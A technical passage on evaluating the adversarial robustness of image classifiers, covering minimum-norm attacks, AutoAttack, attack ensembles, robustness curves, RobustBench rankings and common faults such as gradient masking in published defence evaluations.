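Auto-PGD performs about as well as the best minimum-norm attacks when it is combined with a search over budgets. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size does not determine the step length. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

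DeepFool changed the label on more than 98% of images but scored below 50%. In ℓ∞ it used only about 130 forward passes per image, and even the one-step fast gradient sign method, with a search over budgets, scored higher. These results are the broadest evidence that stopping at the first success gives loose distances, but they don't show how much of the looseness comes from the stopping rule and how much from DeepFool's greedy route to the boundary. VFGA, an ℓ0 attack that also stops early, scored 80.2% on CIFAR-10 but succeeded on only 63.6% of ImageNet images.

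### One attack, several versions

The same attack can score very differently in different software. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. *AttackBench* attributes the gap to the toolbox starting each run from five random points instead of one, which uses up its queries before the search reaches small perturbation budgets. Five starts might help an evaluator who tests a single perturbation budget and has no query limit.

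On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97%. The original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses DLR. The difference in loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10, presumably with these same defaults.

Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute two gradients separately when one would be enough, so they complete fewer steps within the limit. Other implementations can crash, such as the original Brendel–Bethge code, which stops with an error unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image. A paper that reports a distance therefore needs to name the library and settings as well as the attack.

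### Building a team of attacks

Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks, again keeping the smallest distance for each image, and looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among them. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, PDPGD, σ-zero and APGDmin, their own minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. Each attack can run once from its normal start and once towards each of nine wrong classes, and most can also restart from five random points. Each run lasts up to 1,000 queries.

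They chose the allocation with a greedy procedure:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its allocation to a larger multiple of 100, and calculate how much this would raise the team's average optimality per added query.
3. Make the most efficient change, and repeat until the queries are used up or nothing helps.

Suppose 200 more queries would add 0.4 points for FMN, and 1,000 more would add 1 point for PDPGD. FMN's gain per query is twice as large, so the 200 queries go to FMN first.

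The procedure produced teams with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for each norm. Each larger team extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can resume a short evaluation instead of starting again. In the smallest ℓ∞ team, FMN gets 800 queries and APGDmin gets 3,200. In the largest ℓ0 team, σ-zero gets 8,500 of the 12,000 queries.

Scionis and colleagues tested the teams on 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They used 17 networks to choose the allocations and held back the other 13. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the allocations worked about as well on the networks that were held back.

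### The comparison with AutoAttack

The next table compares the 12,000-query teams with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The middle columns cover the whole curve, and the last two cover AutoAttack's usual budgets. For CIFAR-10, these are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. For ImageNet, they are 40, 3 and 4/255, in the same order.

| Norm | AutoAttack's mean optimality | Team's mean optimality | Team at least as good over the curve | Team at least as good at the usual budget | Team's mean robust accuracy, compared with AutoAttack |
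|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at its usual ℓ∞ budget. The team gave a lower accuracy on only one of the 13 networks, and the largest gap in AutoAttack's favour was 0.9 points, or nine images out of 1,000. AutoAttack also needed no more than 6,691 queries per image on these networks, because it drops images once they are misclassified. One run of the team gives a whole robustness curve, but someone who needs only robust accuracy at 8/255 has little reason to switch.

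The gain is clearest in ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the team. Even the 4,000-query team lowered it to 16.8%.

### How far to trust the curve scores

AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Suppose AutoAttack's robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 2, 30% at 4 and 20% at 6, but the evaluator tests only 2 and 6. The line gives 40% at 4, which makes AutoAttack look ten percentage points weaker than it is. Where a curve bends the other way, the line makes AutoAttack look stronger than it is. Robustness curves usually flatten out at large budgets, so the lines probably make AutoAttack look weaker there.

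The reference curve also comes from the same pool as the teams, and AutoAttack is not in that pool. If the pool's closest example is at distance 9 and AutoAttack finds one at 8, the reference stays at 9, and a team that returns 9 still gets full marks for that image. Holding back 13 networks does not remove this bias, because the pool sets the reference for those networks too. Nine of the 13 come from the same paper or code library as one of the other 17, so they are a weak test of how the allocations would do on new kinds of defence.

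The comparison at the usual budgets has neither problem, since it counts the images each method breaks. It supports the advantage in ℓ2 and, less strongly, in ℓ1. In ℓ∞, the higher curve scores are weak evidence of a stronger attack.

All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks cannot faithfully evaluate defences that depend on masked gradients or non-differentiable steps. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, for such cases.

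### Curves that cross

Göpfert and colleagues proposed robustness curves because results at one budget can mislead. Risse and colleagues showed how with five CIFAR-10 networks that share a design but had different training. The table gives their robust accuracy under PGD in ℓ∞:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
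| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. It leads the robust loss by five points at 1/255, but trails it by 11 points at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. The drop from third to fourth place depends on a difference of one point, which is well within the errors that exact verification has revealed in PGD.

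Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

Training a network for one budget may change the slope of its robustness curve near that budget. Risse and colleagues examined two networks trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on clothing pictures, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond 0.1 for many images, which would improve the result reported at that budget more than it improved general robustness.

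Scionis and colleagues ranked their 30 networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places over the range. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. But they observed only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves crossed above the usual budget, so most of the ℓ∞ changes must happen below it, where accuracy on unaltered images still largely determines the order. The usual ℓ∞ ranking is steadier at larger budgets than it is over the whole range.

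### Ranking defences without a budget

Scionis and colleagues use a defence optimality index to rank defences without choosing ε. They take the largest distance that any defence achieves on each image, then divide the area under each defence's curve by the area under the curve of these maxima. Suppose one network has distances of 2, 5 and 9 on three images, and another has distances of 4, 3 and 8. The maxima are 4, 5 and 9, which add to 18, so the networks score 16/18 = 89% and 15/18 = 83%.

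The area under a curve equals the mean distance, and the divisor is the same for every network, so the index ranks defences exactly as their mean distances do. Nobody has to choose a budget, because the index weights all budgets equally, including those at which an attacker could visibly alter the picture.

This can reverse a large lead. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 networks C19 and C9 have robust accuracies of 71.1% and 58.9% under AutoAttack. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 scores slightly higher on the index, at 60.4% against 59.5%. C19 is still the better choice for someone who expects perturbations of at most 0.5.

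The ranking of networks also depends on the norm. C6 ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞, the norm it was trained for, but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. C16, trained for ℓ0, ranks first in ℓ0 and 18th in ℓ∞.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. They reject the new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below the established one's after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. This is sound as a comparison of estimates, but it does not prove which network is more robust, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

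### The case for one standard budget

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard that evaluates each network with AutoAttack at one budget per dataset and norm, rather than over the whole robustness curve. They note that more than 3,000 papers deal with adversarial robustness and that it is often unclear which defences work. Using one attack and one budget makes results from different research groups directly comparable. Each score also measures robustness to a stated threat, such as changes of up to eight brightness levels per colour value.

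A standard attack cannot suit every defence, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. A network's gradients must generally not be zero, its output must not involve randomness, and it must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without making the network much more robust. The *RobustBench* paper also invites attacks tailored to particular defences, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. The leaderboard aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, which is easy to correct because it is a single number.

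These were the leading CIFAR-10 results in the project's own documentation as of May 2026, which leaves out a few networks that are not available for download:

| Norm and budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% |
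| ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |

In late 2020, the best robust accuracies in *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* were 65.87% for ℓ∞ perturbations and 80.53% for ℓ2. A fixed test makes progress easy to follow, but only at the perturbation budgets it uses.

MixedNUTS, the sixth-placed network on this leaderboard in ℓ∞, classifies 95.19% of unaltered images correctly, 1.5 points more than the leader, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 69.71%, four points less than the leader's. If those estimates are about right, the two networks' robustness curves cross between 0 and 8/255, and a user who expects very small perturbations might prefer MixedNUTS.

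### Mean, median and area

An evaluator who has a distance for every image can report the median instead of the mean. The median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. For distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, the mean is 6 and the median is 5. If the last distance were 100, the mean would rise to 23.2 and the median would stay at 5. A few very robust images can therefore raise the mean without changing the median.

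McCoppin and colleagues propose a compromise for users who would not deploy a classifier below some minimum accuracy. Their measure, expected viable performance, is the area under the curve up to the budget at which accuracy falls below that minimum. With a minimum of 50%, the curve for the five images counts only up to a budget of 5, so the area is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4.

The threshold can change which training method looks best. McCoppin and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained at different ℓ2 budgets, with the threshold set at 70% accuracy. Training at 0.5 scored higher than training at larger budgets, which improved accuracy mainly where it was already below 70% and reduced it against small perturbations. Users of this measure choose an acceptable accuracy instead of ε, and may find that choice easier to justify. A postal service, for example, can work out the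 error rate at which automatic sorting of handwritten addresses stops saving money.

### When the attack fails on some images

Failed attacks leave gaps in the list of distances, and how an evaluator fills them can change which network looks more robust. Suppose an attack searches only up to a distance of 10 and finds the exact distance whenever it is below 10. On five images, network A's true distances are 3, 6, 9, 15 and 22, and network B's are 3, 6, 8, 9 and 9. The attack fails on two of A's images and on none of B's.

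| Treatment of failures | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean, for comparison | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Mean without the failures | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Mean with failures set to the largest distance found | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Mean with failures set to the limit of 10 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Median, with failures counted as above 10 | 9 | 8 |

Leaving out the failures makes A, the more robust network, look weaker because it removes A's two most robust images. The median is exact for both networks because the failures only have to lie above the middle value. It stays usable as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. Expected viable performance has a similar advantage if the curve reaches the threshold before the search limit.

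Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it exceeds some limit, such as the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. An evaluator can treat failures the same way, keeping those images in the data and recording their distance as "above 10" instead of inventing a number. The curve is then known up to 10 and unknown beyond it. The area up to that point, 7.6 for A, is the mean distance with every value capped at 10. This area is a fair basis for comparison if the evaluator uses the same limit for both networks and reports it.

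Censoring helps most when runs end at different distances. Suppose a time limit ended one of A's two failed runs at 5 instead of 10. Entering 5 as that image's distance would reduce the mean to 6.6. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for survival times, instead uses the image for as long as there is information about it:

- At 3, one of five images falls, which leaves 80%.
- At 5, the unfinished run drops out, and the curve does not change.
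- At 6, one of the three remaining images falls, which leaves two thirds of 80%, or 53%.
- At 9, one of the last two falls, which leaves 27%.

The area up to 10 is now about 7.3, closer to the 7.6 that complete runs would have given.

The method assumes that whether a run ends early is unrelated to the image's distance. Time limits can break this assumption, because hard images often take longest. In the Reluplex experiment described earlier, the unfinished searches were mostly those with larger attack distances. In such cases, the Kaplan–Meier curve would fall too fast.

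A statistical correction for failed searches estimates only the distances that the attack would have found with a longer search, and these may still be larger than the true minimum distances. When a minimum-norm attack fails, the attack itself is often faulty. Its success rate should be 100%, because an attacker who can change the image without limit can always turn it into a picture of another class. In *AttackBench*, one version of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in ℓ2. An evaluator who sees such a rate should repair or replace the attack before using any statistical correction.

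## Evaluations that overstated robustness, and what the numbers leave out

Published robust accuracies have often fallen when someone ran a better attack. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, they and Athalye described the false sense of security created by obfuscated gradients, a problem closely related to gradient masking. Researchers then drew up guidelines for testing defences. But as *Indicators of Attack Failure* recounts, Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that 13 defences published after those guidelines were still less robust than reported.

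### AutoAttack's re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers, and compared the results with the published accuracies. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of the 49. The figure was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the remaining network it was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts. In nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven. (Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so small differences may be due to chance.)

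The table shows CIFAR-10 defences by Zhang and Xu, Wang and Zhang, Mustafa and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues, with the network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison. The budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Defence | Published accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
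| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.28% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

After the corrections, five networks with published accuracies between 57% and 69%, including the first two in the table, fell below the older network of Mądry and colleagues in the ranking.

Croce and Hein give results for each attack on 11 of the 13 networks with the largest falls. On seven of the 11, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the original evaluation by less than a point or not at all. Better step sizes were therefore not enough on these networks, and the large falls came from using a different loss and targeting particular classes. On Zhang and Xu's network, for example, switching to untargeted DLR with five restarts lowered accuracy from 71.40% to 49.40%, and targeting lowered it to 37.54%. On the other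 four networks, cross-entropy alone lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points from the published figures, so the original attacks were probably badly tuned or too short.

### Seven evaluations and their faults

*Indicators of Attack Failure* repeats the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then repairs the attacks. The table gives robust accuracy under each attack. For Auto-PGD, it shows the lower of the cross-entropy and DLR results.

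| Defence | Main fault in the evaluation | Original attack | Auto-PGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients round to zero | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of unstable predictions | Steps far too small | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps far too small | 75% | 2% | 3% |
| k-winners-take-all | Erratic gradients | 67% | 28% | 9% |
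| Random input transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on the wrong model | 74% | 51% | 1% |

Auto-PGD corrects the first four faults without adjustment, provided the evaluator tries both the cross-entropy and DLR losses. On defensive distillation, robust accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. The last three faults need an attack designed for the defence.

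The attack on the diverse ensemble took ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031. Starting from the original image, it could change a pixel by at most 0.030, so it could not reach the edge of the allowed ball. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

The original attacks on the detector and on deep neural rejection multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign. If a pixel's gradient is 0.0001 and the step size is 0.01, the pixel moves by only a millionth per step, and fifty such steps leave the image almost unchanged.

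Against k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averages the gradient over 2,000 random points near the current image. If the errors at those points are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about 45, the square root of 2,000, and leaves the direction the points share. The attack lowered accuracy to 9%. When Croce and Hein tested the same defence with Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy fell to about 20%. Both figures are far below the original 67%, which is good evidence that most of that accuracy was due to gradient masking.

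JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the original evaluation ran DeepFool on the network without compression and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. DeepFool stops just past the unprotected network's boundary, and compression can easily undo such a small change. The repaired attack compresses the image normally when it computes the scores, but computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. It also continues past the boundary to make the network's confidence in the wrong answer as high as possible. This attack reduced accuracy from 74% to 1%.

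### Software that discards a success

The last-iterate rule, which can discard an earlier success, was widespread. *Indicators of Attack Failure* found it in the PGD code of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and torchattacks.

In the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, the attack found and then discarded a successful adversarial example on 23% of the images. Checking every iterate would have lowered the robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%, even without fixing the gradients. The share was 33% for random input transformations, although with that defense the predicted label can also change between runs on the same image. The same fault affected 12% of the files in a test of a Windows malware detector.

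AutoAttack has a related fault. If it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This doesn't matter when the evaluator is measuring only the robust accuracy of the network under attack. But in a transfer test it can hide a success, because a perturbation that fails to fool the substitute model may still fool the target.

The suggested repair is a wrapper that records the misclassified image with the lowest attack loss during the run, usually the most confident mistake. This gives the right robust accuracy, but an evaluator who wants to measure distance needs to record the misclassified image with the smallest perturbation instead.

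### Six warning signs

Silent Success is one of six automatic tests in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. The other five look for these signs:

- The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it.
- The loss changes by at least 10% on average when the image moves to random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001.
- The best loss is still improving near the end. The test compares the improvement over the last ten steps with the whole range of the loss during the run, and gives a warning at 1%.
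- The attack fools a substitute model but not the real defence.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation, although adversarial examples must then exist.

In the second test, the average change was 41% for k-winners-take-all and 100% for random transformations, but about 3% or less for the other seven models, including two with sound evaluations.

The last test is harder to interpret. The paper used it to check Auto-PGD on six recent robust networks, and it gave a warning for all six. Five networks had warnings on two to five of ten images, and the sixth had them on all ten. The paper calls all six evaluations unreliable, but an attack that fails when the perturbation size is unlimited may still search a small ball well. One of the five networks, by Carmon and colleagues, had an accuracy of 55% to 59% under Auto-PGD on 100 images, and 59.53% under Croce and Hein's full AutoAttack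 on the whole test set. The warning is a good reason to try another attack, but it does not show that the accuracy is wrong. The paper also points out that passing all six tests does not prove an evaluation correct.

### A multi-scale ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presents a defence that, without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. With light adversarial training, it reached about 78% and 51%. These results would have been among the best of the time, if not the best.

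*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) divides the defence into three parts. First, the defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and gives the network all of them at once. For CIFAR images, the copies are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. Second, it takes predictions from several layers inside the network as well as the last. Third, it combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

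CrossMax limits the influence of any single predictor. Suppose two predictors give a picture of a cat scores of 4 and 3 for "cat" and 1 each for "dog", while an attacker has made a third give 0 for "cat" and 20 for "dog". The mean score favours "dog", by 7.3 to 2.3. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score, which leaves 0, 0 and −20 for "cat" and −3, −2 and 0 for "dog". It then subtracts each class's highest value, which is zero for both classes here, and takes the median. "Cat" wins by 0 to −2. (When it combines layers of one network, the defence uses a value of a chosen rank, such as the third highest, instead of the median.)

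The predictor that decides a class's score changes as the attacker tries to influence it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan see this as an advantage, but it also makes gradients a poor guide for an attack. Each gradient describes only the predictor that currently decides the score, and another may decide it after the next step. The random noise makes the gradients even less reliable. An attack can therefore fail even where adversarial examples exist, so the high accuracies under AutoAttack are weak evidence of robustness. A suitable test would average each gradient over many random draws and take account of all the predictors. Croce and Hein already average 20 gradients per step for randomised defences.

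Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argue that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret, and they show such changes for their own model. This is interesting evidence about the model's features, but as evidence of robustness it has the same weakness as the accuracy figures, because it covers only the perturbations their attacks found.

### When the first misclassification is the wrong test

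Some defences reject inputs when the classifier's prediction is too uncertain. An attack on such a defence succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong answer and accepts the input, so an attacker who stops at the first misclassification may stop too early.

The two-pixel linear classifier from earlier shows the difference. Suppose it turns its score s into a probability for the correct class of 1/(1 + e^(−4s)), and rejects any input whose more likely class has a probability below 0.8. The original input has a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.88, so the classifier accepts it. As the attacker lowers both pixels by the same amount, three things happen:

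| Change to each pixel | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.022 | The classifier starts to reject the input |
| 0.071 | The more likely class becomes the wrong one, but the classifier still rejects the input |
| 0.121 | The classifier accepts the input and gives the wrong answer |

The distance that matters for this defence is 0.121, and using 0.071 would understate its robustness. But if an attack stops at 0.071 and the evaluator then tests the result against the full defence, the defence rejects it and the attack counts as a failure. At a budget of 0.15, the evaluator would wrongly call the input robust, even though an attack can succeed at 0.121.

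Maximizing the usual loss may not produce a confident mistake either. With ten classes, if the correct one has a probability of 0.05 and the other nine share the rest equally, the cross-entropy loss is 3.0, but the defence rejects the input because no class is above 0.11. If the correct class has 0.15 and one wrong class has 0.85, the loss is only 1.9, yet the defence accepts the wrong answer. The attacker should instead raise the probability of one chosen wrong class until it passes the confidence threshold.

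The two defences in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that can reject inputs show how much the choice of loss can matter. Against the detector of unstable predictions, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy but only to 68% with DLR, because the attack with DLR could not avoid rejection. Deep neural rejection treats "reject" as an extra class, and PGD sometimes got stuck in that class. Against this defence, accuracy was 20% with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. Far from the training data, the defence gives all classes nearly the same score, so the DLR loss divides by a number close to zero.

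An evaluator also has to report how many unaltered images the defence rejects, since a classifier that rejected everything would never give a wrong answer. In some uses, rejection is a success for the attacker. In the example above, a change of 0.022 is enough to stop the classifier from answering.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele's confidence-calibrated adversarial training, published in 2020, is a defence of this kind. It trains the network to be less confident on adversarial examples, so that a threshold can reject them. In the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues, their CIFAR-10 network (labelled C14) has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and it ranks last of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks in all four norms. But Scionis and colleagues count any misclassification as a success and mention no rejection threshold. Their results therefore show that the network's label is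 easy to change, but don't show that the altered images would get past the full defence.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* reports 90% robust accuracy for a network from the same paper, under Auto-PGD at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the 2026 test, however, AutoAttack took only about 195 queries per image, roughly one 100-step run of Auto-PGD, so its first attack must have succeeded on nearly every image. Neither paper explains the difference, which might come from the version of the network or from how each program computed the gradients. The warning about the 90% figure was justified, because this was the only case in which the attack without a limit failed on all ten images.

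### Changes that norms do not measure

Even an exact adversarial distance measures only one kind of change. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel doesn't affect how a person reads it, but if the digit contains a sharp white stroke 20 pixels high, the shift changes 40 pixels by the full range from black to white. The perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 6.3, far beyond the usual budgets. A classifier could withstand every perturbation within those budgets and still fail on the shifted digit. Scionis and colleagues leave out patches and changes to an image's content, and suggest adding both to their pool of attacks.

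A perturbation within the budget may change what a person sees, so that the original label is no longer correct. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% on ten equally common classes. More generally, if two pictures from different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both. The classifier gives that picture only one label, so it cannot be robust on both originals.

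Few pairs of ordinary photographs are within 8/255 of each other, so this argument sets no useful limit at that distance. A change that small could still matter for a blurred or ambiguous picture. Finding out how often requires showing perturbed images to people, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) includes such studies.

The adversarial distance also assumes an attacker who can find the best perturbation, which usually requires full access to the model. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack had only the model's scores and 5,000 queries. It left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 53.10% accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the full AutoAttack. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the figures were 46.8% and 27.6%. A network can therefore be safer in use than its robust accuracy suggests, as long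 as the attacker's access stays limited. Relying on limited access is risky because the model may leak or the attacker may find a good substitute model.

### How far machine and human categories differ

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look beyond small changes to test images and study, for each class, the set of all possible images to which a network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. They sample images from this set by starting each one from random noise and taking gradient steps to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9.

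They then measure in how many directions the sample varies. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its principal directions, their main measure is

dimension = (sum of the λ's)² / (sum of the squared λ's)

With variances of 4, 4 and 0, the dimension is 64/32 = 2. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 also give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a dimension of about 10 by this measure. The corresponding set for a network with ordinary training and 0% robust accuracy had a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. That set extends in almost every direction, so it probably comes close to any given image. In a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid, each direction it does not cover adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image.

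Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including one by Bartoldson and colleagues, and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Even for the most robust networks, it was about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. Nearly all the sampled images looked like noise. People could recognise a horse, dog or deer only in images from the most robust networks, and only for a few classes with low dimensions. A network with a robust accuracy of 71% can therefore still be very confident that some noise is an animal, and tests near real photographs do not detect this.

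The correlation supports the idea that robustness and human-like categories go together, but it doesn't show that a lower dimension causes robustness. The threshold of 0.9 may also explain part of the correlation. Robust networks typically give their correct answers on test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The same threshold is much stricter for robust networks and may admit a narrower set of images. Setting each network's threshold according to its usual confidence would help separate the two explanations.

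### A necessary check

Defenders of norm-bounded tests can accept all these limits and still argue that a model that fails such a test would also fail against a broader attacker. If an attacker can make every change within the norm budget and others too, such as shifts and patches, robust accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than robust accuracy within the budget. Croce and Hein are similarly modest about AutoAttack, which they propose as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

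The argument holds only if the attacker can make the changes used in the test, and outside images they often can't. Changing each byte of a program by a small amount would usually break it, and the numerical difference between two bytes is a poor measure of how differently they function. For Android malware, *Indicators of Attack Failure* uses an attack that can only add new objects to an app, and sets the budget as the number of objects added. The detector it tested caught 58% of malicious apps when the attacker could add five objects, and none when the attacker could add 25.
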